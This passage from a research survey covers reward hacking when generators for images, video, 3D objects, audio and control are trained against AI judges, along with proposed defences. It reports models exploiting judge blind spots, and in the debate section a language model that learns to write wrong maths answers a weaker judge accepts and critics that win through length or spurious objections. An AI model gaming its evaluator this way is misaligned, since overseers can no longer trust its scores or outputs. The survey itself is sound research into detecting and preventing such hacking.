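With a fixed set of pairs, the judge labels every pair before training begins. The generator gets no reward for unusual outputs it produces during training, so it can learn only the biases already in the labels, but it can exaggerate them. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, and the model ended up writing answers with about 81. A judge with a slight preference for headings would have produced the same labels without ever seeing an answer with that many.

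DPO on fixed pairs shows other signs of over-optimisation. Guo and colleagues' offline DPO began to overfit, and long Diffusion-DPO training spoiled the colours and textures of Fu and colleagues' images.

When the judge labels fresh pairs during training, it evaluates the generator's current outputs. It can then reject an output with 81 headings, but if it favors such outputs, each round of labels will push the generator further toward them. Each label records only which output won, though, so an output gains nothing from winning by a large amount.

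Reinforcement learning against a live score, as in direct-RLAIF, removes that limit, because an output with an extreme score can earn an extreme reward. Some methods for image generators also pass the judge's gradient back into the generator, so each update moves in the direction that raises the score fastest. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers suspected this access to the gradient makes hacking more likely.

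Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reinforcement learning and DPO both push a generator towards the judge's blind spots. How much the risk differs between the three kinds of training is less clear, because the experiments on each used different models and judges. Most detailed studies of hacking, including those below, use live scores.

### What image generators exploit

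Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. They used three rewards. HPS predicts which images people like. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks that the requested objects are present. ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, judges whether an image matches its prompt. They also trained a version on HPS and Grounding DINO together, and tracked each run with several scoring models.

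Training mostly improved the scores closest to the reward. With HPS as the reward, aesthetic scores rose but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the reward rose while scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. PickScore, which none of the runs used as a reward, did not improve consistently in any of them.

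The images changed in ways that fit each reward. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, while training with Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested object. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar effect in diffusion models, where training on GenEval alone produced images with the right objects and little or no background.

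Hong, Kao and colleagues saw other faults with every reward they tried, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as faulty in these ways. A scoring model that ignored the faults would give the clean image the higher score about half the time. HPS did so for 53% of the pairs and the aesthetic scorer for 42%. Grounding DINO and ORM scored most pairs as ties. ImageReward was the best of the existing models, at 68%.

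The proposed remedy is another judge, ArtifactReward, which asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. An automatic procedure rewrote the question several times, using about 200 labelled images to find the wording that best separated clean images from faulty ones. The final prompt lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors as faults to look for, and says to ignore deliberate artistic style. With this prompt, ArtifactReward chose the clean image in 80% of pairs containing one clean and one faulty image.

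Adding ArtifactReward to training improved realism in every case. These are GPT-4o's realism grades, from 0 to 1, on a benchmark called WISE:

| Reward | Janus-Pro 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
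| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

In the first column, however, the small model became more realistic under every reward, so by this measure it was not hacking in the strict sense. Only the larger model fell below its starting point, and only with HPS or Grounding DINO alone. But GPT-4o is a doubtful grader of realism. It judged anatomy barely better than chance in Parthasarathy and colleagues' tests, so it may miss malformed bodies. No people compared the trained models' images.

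ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic grade of the HPS-trained models, from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small one, probably because it discouraged strong colours. ArtifactReward is also a live score, so a model trained for longer could learn to produce faults that it misses.

A more accurate judge can also be exploited. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a judge from a diffusion model and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. It matched people's choices on 71.5% of pairs, averaged over four test sets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3. When they trained SD3.5-Medium against this judge, the judge's score and PickScore both rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell.

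By step 780, the generator was sometimes adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it had drifted towards an anime or illustrated style when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the added people to the judge, which tends to give higher scores to images with people in them. They give examples but don't report how often either problem occurred. PickScore was also trained on human choices, so it may share some of the judge's biases and show the problem late.

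### Loss of variety

A generator can also raise its score by producing the same kind of image every time. Each image may look good alone, so a test that grades images one by one would miss the problem. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench to measure this lack of variety. Its 3,200 prompts ask for particular faces, art styles, numbers of objects, and levels of brightness, contrast or saturation.

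There are four measures. Face similarity is the average similarity between the portraits' face embeddings, so lower is better. Style coverage compares the generated pictures with a collection of real paintings and estimates how much of the collection's range they reach. Layout variety is one minus the average overlap between object positions in images from the same prompt. Tonal variety is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

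The table shows what happened when they trained FLUX.1-dev against HPS v2.1 with several methods:

| Training | HPS v2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
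| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models, received the highest score from the judge but lost three quarters of the style coverage. Because the prompts specify styles and faces, this is also a failure to follow instructions. GenEval scores fell too, from 0.66 to 0.52. Twenty people then chose which of the five models best produced the variety specified in the prompts. For tone, they picked the untrained model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

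Chen, Hu and colleagues propose D²-Align as a remedy. HPS v2.1 scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's, and they noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image. They learn a vector that shifts the prompt's embedding, rather than choosing such words by hand. They first freeze the generator and train the vector to raise the scores of the generator's existing images. They then freeze the vector and train the generator on scores computed with the shifted embedding.

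D²-Align preserved or increased variety on all four measures, and people chose it most often for tone, at 33.7%. However, it trained the generator for 20 steps, compared with 300 for the two GRPO methods, and stopped at a lower HPS score. D²-Align's steps use the judge's gradient, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but some of the variety may have survived because the generator optimised the score less. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety, but it didn't raise the score.

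### Staying close to the reference model

The standard defence is the KL penalty, but the formula above suggests its weakness. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the effects of the judge's errors and its correct preferences by the same factor.

Liang, Zhang and Yang found this pattern in training. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without it showed similar hacking. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays hacking, though they report no figures for this comparison. Liu, Yang and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty and other restraints delayed the unrequested people and the drift towards animation.

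He and colleagues provide figures, but at equal training time instead of equal reward. They trained SD3.5-Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. HPSv3 and PickScore took no part in training:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
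| KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the generator nearly maximised GenEval but became clearly worse on the other measures. With one, it improved on both HPSv3 and PickScore but reached only 0.81 on GenEval. The penalty may not be the reason for the better results, because Liang, Zhang and Yang's finding suggests that an unpenalised run stopped at 0.81 would have looked just as good.

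### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty only where the judge seems to be wrong. For each image in a batch, it computes the share of the other images that score lower, both on the reward that training maximises and on two other scoring models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. The image's uncertainty is the first share minus the average of the other two. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.65. Penalising the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch, was enough to prevent the worst hacking.

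GARDO also resets the reference model to the current generator whenever the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. Finally, it multiplies the learning signal for each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the same group. This rewards variety without rewarding strange images that score badly.

In the table, GARDO matches the GenEval score of unpenalised training and avoids most of the damage. Removing the variety bonus lowers HPSv3 from 9.27 to 8.61, so the selective penalty doesn't explain all of the gain. GARDO also improved the generator's ability to draw ten objects, although the training prompts had only one to nine. It drew ten correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% after training without a penalty, 9% after training with a strong KL penalty and 1% before training.

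He and colleagues say that GARDO matches and sometimes surpasses the original model on unseen measures. But GARDO uses two of those measures, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, to pick suspicious images, so they aren't independent. On HPSv3 and PickScore, GARDO ends slightly below the original model. In a second task, which rewarded legible text, HPSv3 fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, so quality may still have been slipping slowly. Because GARDO resets the reference model, nothing limits the generator's total drift over a long run.

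### Pooling rewards

Another defence is to maximise several scores at once, so that a trick that raises one lowers another. The generator trains directly against the combined scores, unlike in RankDPO, which uses five scoring models to label fixed pairs. When Liang, Zhang and Yang added HPS to GenEval, the missing backgrounds returned. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a CLIP score to HPS v2.1, Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044, but still below the untrained model's 0.179.

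Pooling judges gives only partial protection against hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues still saw saturated colours and distorted objects when they used HPS and Grounding DINO together, which is unsurprising, since neither could recognise most of the distortions. Liang, Zhang and Yang report that pooling delays hacking and makes it milder, but that shortcuts can still dominate if training lasts long enough. They also recommend stopping training early.

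A poor judge can even make the pool worse. Ba and colleagues tested how often four scoring models matched human choices between good images. CLIP matched them 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. They then trained SD3.5-Turbo on different combinations of these models and compared the results with their method, PG-OT.

PG-OT starts by generating 50 images per prompt and scoring them with all four models. It keeps the images that no other image matches or beats on every score, a set known as the Pareto frontier. Training moves the scores of other images towards this frontier, so each prompt has a target the generator has already reached. GPT-4o periodically checks the images for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, training drops the weak scoring model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In a second phase, training uses the remaining strong models to find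 better images.

Ten people compared images on 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's images this often:

| PG-OT compared with | Win rate for PG-OT |
|---|---|
| SD3.5-Turbo before training | 76.3% |
| Training on HP alone | 61.3% |
| Training on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum of all four scores | 79.6% |

PG-OT won slightly more often against the weighted sum than against the untrained model. This comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the weighted sum achieved little or nothing. Training only on HP, one of the two most accurate scorers, came closest to PG-OT, so choosing better judges may matter more than using more of them.

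Ba and colleagues blame hacking partly on giving every prompt the same target. In their example, the loss is a constant $C$ minus the weighted scores. But $C$ disappears from the gradient, so it can't affect training. A more likely problem is that this loss keeps falling as the scores rise, however high they already are. PG-OT's frontier gives the scores a stopping point.

### Comparing images instead of scoring them

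GRPO can magnify tiny errors in the judge's scores. It subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Three images with scores of 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 therefore get the same learning signal as three with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, even if the differences among the first three are only noise.

Pref-GRPO, another method for image generators, has a preference model compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. He et al. credit it with a more robust signal, but object that it takes a lot of compute and works only with judges that can compare images. A group of 24 images needs 276 comparisons, but only 24 scores if each image is scored separately. Their alternative, which needs less compute, is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the table above, that raised HPSv3 only from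 6.73 to 6.91, far below the untrained model's 9.70.

Win rates did better than separate scores in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' language-model experiment. Using win rates also removes the benefit of pushing a score higher and higher, because an image that already beats the rest of its group gains nothing from a higher score. But it doesn't change the judge's preferences. If the judge favours saturated colours, the most saturated image in each group keeps winning, and the next group is more saturated.

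### A critic for a weaker judge

A language model may learn to write wrong answers that a weaker judge can't fault. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could help prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used reference answers only to measure the results of this training.

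In the baseline, the generator writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In debate, a critic also writes a short argument against the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. The same model serves as generator and critic, with different prompts. The judge votes eight times. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. If six votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

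Kenton and colleagues measure hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge accepts 60 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, the correlation is 0.52. If the generator then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.93, while the correlation would fall to 0.25.

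The baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's correlation and the generator's accuracy fell. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reference answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the reference answers. The gain at the peak was only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without reference answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and would probably train past that point. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but they could offset this by letting the generator reply to the critic.

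Part of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems, so in a given number of steps the generator had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

Debate can also move the hacking from the generator to the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer arguments and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also truncated explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments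 used mathematics problems, which have correct answers. Debate training would be most useful for tasks without them, such as open-ended research, where hacking would be much harder to detect.

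## Video, 3D, audio and control tasks

A judge can't take in a video, a sound or a robot's behaviour all at once, as it can a short text or a single image, because these unfold over time. A 3D object may look right in a picture yet fall over. For these outputs, developers have changed what the judge compares and sometimes replaced the judge, but they have needed to make fewer changes to the loss.

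### Video

Diffusion-DPO extends easily to video generators because its error can be computed over all the frames of a clip, but good preference pairs are harder to get. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had people compare five-second clips generated from independent noise. Often one clip was clean but almost still, while the other had the requested movement but also distorted limbs or flicker. People tended to choose the clean one, so DPO taught the generator to produce less motion. On 419 prompts about human actions, an automatic measure of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6.

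To fix this, they make both clips from the same real video by mixing in 65% to 80% noise and having the generator remove it. The early denoising steps determine motion, and starting from a partly noised video skips them, so both clips keep the real video's motion and differ mainly in detail.

The two clips also line up in time, which helps with another problem. In over 60% of the pairs, each clip was better in at least one second. DenseDPO therefore uses a label $l_f$ for each one-second segment $f$, which is 1 if the first clip is better there and −1 if the second is:

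$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_f l_f\,\big[s_f(x^0)-s_f(x^1)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_f$ is the change in the generator's error on that segment relative to the reference model, and tied segments drop out of the sum. The loss applies one sigmoid to the whole clip, so correctly ranked segments can reduce the weight on a wrongly ranked one. Suppose three segments have reward differences of 2, 2 and −1, where a positive value means the generator agrees with the label. The sum is 3, and every segment gets a weight of 0.05, including the one that the generator still ranks wrongly. A separate log-sigmoid for each segment would give the wrongly ranked segment a weight of 0.73.

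DenseDPO raised the motion score slightly, to 84.7, and otherwise did about as well as ordinary DPO with a third as many labelled pairs. Short segments also suit AI judges, as their agreement with human labels shows:

| Judge | One-second segments | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward (trained on video preferences) | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3 | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, majority vote over segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

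Training on o3's segment labels gave scores of 0.842 for matching the prompt and 0.368 for visual quality, close to the 0.863 and 0.376 from training on human labels. However, o3 labelled 55,000 pairs, while people labelled only 10,000. The scores also came from an AI model, VisionReward. Training on o3's labels for whole clips slightly lowered the score for matching the prompt, from the untrained generator's 0.770 to 0.759.

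Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, use real videos as the preferred outputs, so no judge has to pick the winner. They collected footage of everyday actions such as eating, walking and sport, and used a VLM and then people to remove unsuitable clips. For each real clip, the generator, CogVideoX-5B, makes three rejected clips from the same caption. The loss is Diffusion-DPO with the error measured on the predicted clean video instead of the noise. The reference model is slowly updated toward the generator during training.

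People ranked the videos from five versions of the generator, and Cheng and colleagues converted the ranks into scores:

| Training | Overall quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuning on real clips | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| DPO on generated clips, labels from a reward model (VideoAlign) | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuning weighted by a reward model (LiFT) | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 |

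RealDPO calls these figures win rates, but pairwise win rates among five versions would average 50% and these do not, so only their order is easy to interpret. Training the generator to imitate good footage made it worse, while training it on the contrast between that footage and its own attempts helped. Qwen2-VL, an AI grader, did not detect this advantage in motion, giving RealDPO 91.7% and both reward-model methods 92.0%.

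Real footage also differs from generated clips in lighting and camera work, which the generator may learn along with the movement. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* reduces these differences by pairing a real video with the generator's reconstruction of it. It then concentrates the DPO loss on the frames the generator reconstructs worst.

*PhyGDPO* (2025) compares a real video with a group of generated ones and uses a VLM's physics scores to guide training. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with the Plackett-Luce model, in which output 1 ranks first with probability $e^{r_1}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

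*PhyCo* (2026) keeps the log-sigmoid but needs only one video. A VLM answers questions about the physics in a generated clip, and the loss is

$$L=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\zeta_+^{(i)}-\zeta_-^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\zeta_+$ and $\zeta_-$ are the VLM's raw scores for the correct and incorrect answers to question $i$. The gradient passes back through the VLM into the generator, so the VLM is a live judge and open to reward hacking. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes a wider move towards rewards based on physical plausibility instead of visual appeal.

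### Image editing

A judge of image edits needs to see the original picture as well as the result. If the instruction is to paint a car red, an edit that also changes the street behind the car has failed, even if the result is attractive.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, tested judges on 3,072 pairs of edits that experts had compared. Some pairs tested whether the edit followed the instruction, some whether the rest of the image stayed the same (consistency), and some overall quality:

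| Judge | Instruction | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| EditScore-7B, one reading | 59.2% | 59.1% | 65.9% |
| EditScore-7B, average of four readings | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.7% |

The general-purpose models were all worst at consistency, which requires a detailed comparison of two images. A judge gets credit only if it gives the better edit a higher score, so ties count as errors, and Qwen's 43.5% doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing. Averaging four readings breaks many ties, which may explain much of EditScore's improvement.

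EditScore is a set of Qwen2.5-VL models trained on GPT-4.1's scores. It gives an edit one score for following the instruction and leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and another for image quality, then takes their geometric mean. An edit that gets 4 on the first and 25 on the second ends up with 10, so high image quality can't fully make up for ignoring the instruction.

Flow-GRPO then trains the editor directly on this score, without a pairwise loss. The editing model OmniGen2's benchmark score rose from 6.28 to 6.68 with EditScore-7B as the judge, compared with 6.42 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 6.73 with GPT-4.1.

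In another test, Luo, Wang and colleagues trained one version of EditScore on GPT-4.1's scores and another on GPT-5's. GPT-5 was the more accurate judge, but the version trained on GPT-4.1's scores led to a slightly better editor, whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 graded the results. They attribute this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores. A wider spread should not matter by itself, because GRPO rescales each group's rewards, but it could help if it came with fewer ties or with less noise relative to the real differences.

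### 3D objects and a physics simulator

For some properties, a developer can replace the judge's opinion with a measurement. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *DSO* for TRELLIS, a model that turns a picture into a 3D object. The objects often topple even when the picture shows something that stands. The team generated 312,000 objects, four for each picture, and placed each one upright in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They counted an object as stable if it came to rest tilted less than 20 degrees.

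Li, Zheng and colleagues applied the Diffusion-DPO loss to preference pairs, each with a stable and an unstable object generated from the same picture. They also tried their own loss, direct reward optimisation (DRO), which lowers the noise error on stable objects and raises it on unstable ones. DRO needs neither pairs nor a reference model. But it has no sigmoid, so an object's weight never shrinks during training, and the loss can keep falling without limit as the error on unstable objects grows.

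They tested the results on 780 pictures of 65 objects that were not in the training data:

| Training | Stable objects | Average tilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 14.1° |
| Fine-tuning on stable objects | 89.5% | 10.2° |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° |

The objects matched the true shapes at least as well as before. DPO gave similar results with a sixteenth of the data, and training only on AI-generated pictures still raised stability to 93.5% with DPO and 97.6% with DRO.

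Position, length and style do not bias a simulator's judgments, and there are no disagreements among raters for the Bradley-Terry model to describe. But the simulator measures only one property, whether the object stands. When training went on too long, TRELLIS began adding a flat base under the object. These objects did stand, but the criterion did not penalise a base that was missing from the picture. This kind of reward hacking can occur even when the judge makes no errors.

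### Audio

Text-to-audio generators produce sounds from descriptions such as "birdsong followed by thunder". Their outputs are usually scored with CLAP, which represents a text and a sound as vectors and measures their similarity, much as CLIP does for images. *Tango 2* (2024) used CLAP to select about 15,000 preference pairs. Even the rejected sound had to match the prompt to some degree, and each pair had to meet the selection criteria under two versions of CLAP.

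*TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) makes new preference pairs as the generator improves. In each of five rounds, the generator produces five sounds for each of 20,000 prompts, and the sounds with the highest and lowest CLAP scores for each prompt form a pair. The loss is Diffusion-DPO adapted to flow matching, plus the ordinary training loss on the preferred sound. This extra term slowed the rise in the preferred sound's error but did not stop it. *Reg-DPO* (2025), which trains video generators, also adds a fine-tuning term to DPO.

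When Hung and colleagues trained TangoFlux on the same set of pairs in every round, its CLAP score peaked in the second round and then fell, but with new pairs it kept rising until the fourth. Preference training raised the score from 0.431 to 0.480 overall. The generated sounds also became statistically closer to real recordings, which is better evidence of improvement because the pairs were selected using a different version of CLAP. People preferred TangoFlux to three other generators, but they did not compare it with its earlier version.

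CLAP is poor at judging the order of events. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonate*, instead ask an audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, whether a sound contains the described events, and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. On one set of sounds, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for this judge and 0.48 for CLAP. They trained a generator in several ways, with the related model Qwen3-Omni as a grader:

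| Training | CLAP score | Qwen3-Omni score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.651 |
| DPO | 0.462 | 0.676 |
| GRPO, CLAP as judge | 0.479 | 0.711 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-Omni as judge | 0.476 | 0.737 |

GRPO did better than DPO even with CLAP as the judge, so the better judge accounts for only part of the gain. Ten audio experts also rated the final model higher than the untrained one, with scores out of 5 of 3.86 versus 3.44 for quality and 3.83 versus 3.37 for relevance.

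A soundtrack must also be in sync with its video. For *V2A-DPO*, Chan, Gang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that combines five automatic measures, including one of the delay between picture and sound. A small network, trained on 10,000 human ratings, turns these measures into a verdict of good, medium or bad. The judge supplied about 46,000 preference pairs, and the researchers added 2,000 labelled by humans because the measures do not capture how immersive a sound is.

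DPO on these pairs reduced the timing error of the generator MMAudio from 0.44 to 0.35 seconds. The judge included timing error, but DPO also reduced the distance from real recordings, which the judge did not include, from 60.6 to 51.4. Reinforcement learning with the same judge reached a distance of 54.8.

Papers that use a better judge do not always use it to make the preference pairs. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) filters its training data with a model of musical preferences but selects its preference pairs by CLAP score alone.

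### Control

In games, robotics and traffic control, the output is a series of actions. The judge compares two stretches of behaviour, but the agent needs a reward at every step, so developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used AI preferences to train an agent for the dungeon game NetHack. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) cites it as an early success with AI labels.

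Robotics researchers often use a VLM as the judge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reduces each stretch of behaviour to a single image. It also describes an alternative loss for noisy labels, the mean absolute error $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. The gradient weight of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.02 at a reward difference of $\Delta=-4$, compared with 0.98 for the usual loss. Labels that strongly contradict the reward model therefore have little effect on training, even when they are right.

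Other work changes what the VLM is asked to compare. *SPEAR* (2026) predicts which pairs the VLM can tell apart and asks only about those. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the VLM rank groups of scenes and fits the rewards with the Plackett-Luce model.

*Robometer* (2026) drops the Bradley-Terry loss. Its network takes both recordings as input together and predicts which one better follows the instruction, instead of scoring each alone. In one test, this raised the model's score for ranking behaviour from 0.325 to 0.655.

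Zhao and colleagues study an agent with conflicting goals. It controls the lights at a simulated four-way junction and should let many vehicles through while keeping carbon emissions low. Developers usually combine such goals in a weighted sum, which requires them to find good weights. In this study, the developer instead describes the desired trade-off in words, asking for a lower environmental impact with little or no loss of throughput.

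A program turns each traffic scene into text that lists the queues, the vehicles that passed and the carbon emitted. The small language model GPT-4.1-nano assesses two scenes on each goal, compares them, and outputs 1 or 2 for the better scene, or 0 for unsure. Three reward networks train on these labels, and GPT-4.1-nano next labels the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most. After each reward model update, new rewards replace the old ones throughout the agent's stored experience.

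The agent did better than agents trained on throughput or emissions alone. Compared with the best of nine weighted sums, it had similar throughput but slightly higher carbon emissions, about 65 grams per second against 60. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 labels cost $0.10 to $0.20, based on one to two million tokens. That is at most 100 tokens per label, which seems too few to describe even one scene, so the real cost was probably higher, though still small.

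The judge answered 0 for 44% of the pairs, and training discarded them. If these were often pairs in which one scene had more throughput and the other had lower emissions, the reward model learned least about the trade-off that the developer cared about. A loss that accepts ties, such as the Rao-Kupper version, could use some of the information in these pairs.

A second experiment tested whether the prompt's wording could steer the agent. Traffic was equal in both directions. The north-south road carried about half of it when the instruction was to balance the two directions, 58% when it was to prioritise that road because of buses, and 77% when it was to keep throughput high for possible emergency vehicles. Changing the prompt therefore shifted the split as intended, but did not control it exactly.

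### What carried over

The log-sigmoid of a reward difference carried over to these tasks almost unchanged. For video, 3D objects and audio, developers kept the structure of Diffusion-DPO but changed the error it measures, summed that error over segments, or added a term for the preferred output. The error on the preferred output can still rise, a weakness carried over from Diffusion-DPO. Control tasks mostly use the same Bradley-Terry loss as the reward models for chatbots. EditScore and Resonate replace the pairwise loss with GRPO on a judge's score, which is also common for text and images.

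Developers had to find new ways to label pairs because general-purpose judges were unreliable on five-second clips and on the unchanged parts of edited images, and CLAP was poor at judging the order of sounds. They trained specialised judges, split the output into pieces that an existing judge could handle, measured the property in a simulator, or used real footage as the preferred sample. The way pairs were made also mattered. In DenseDPO, starting both clips from the same real video preserved most of the motion, even before any change to the labels or the loss.
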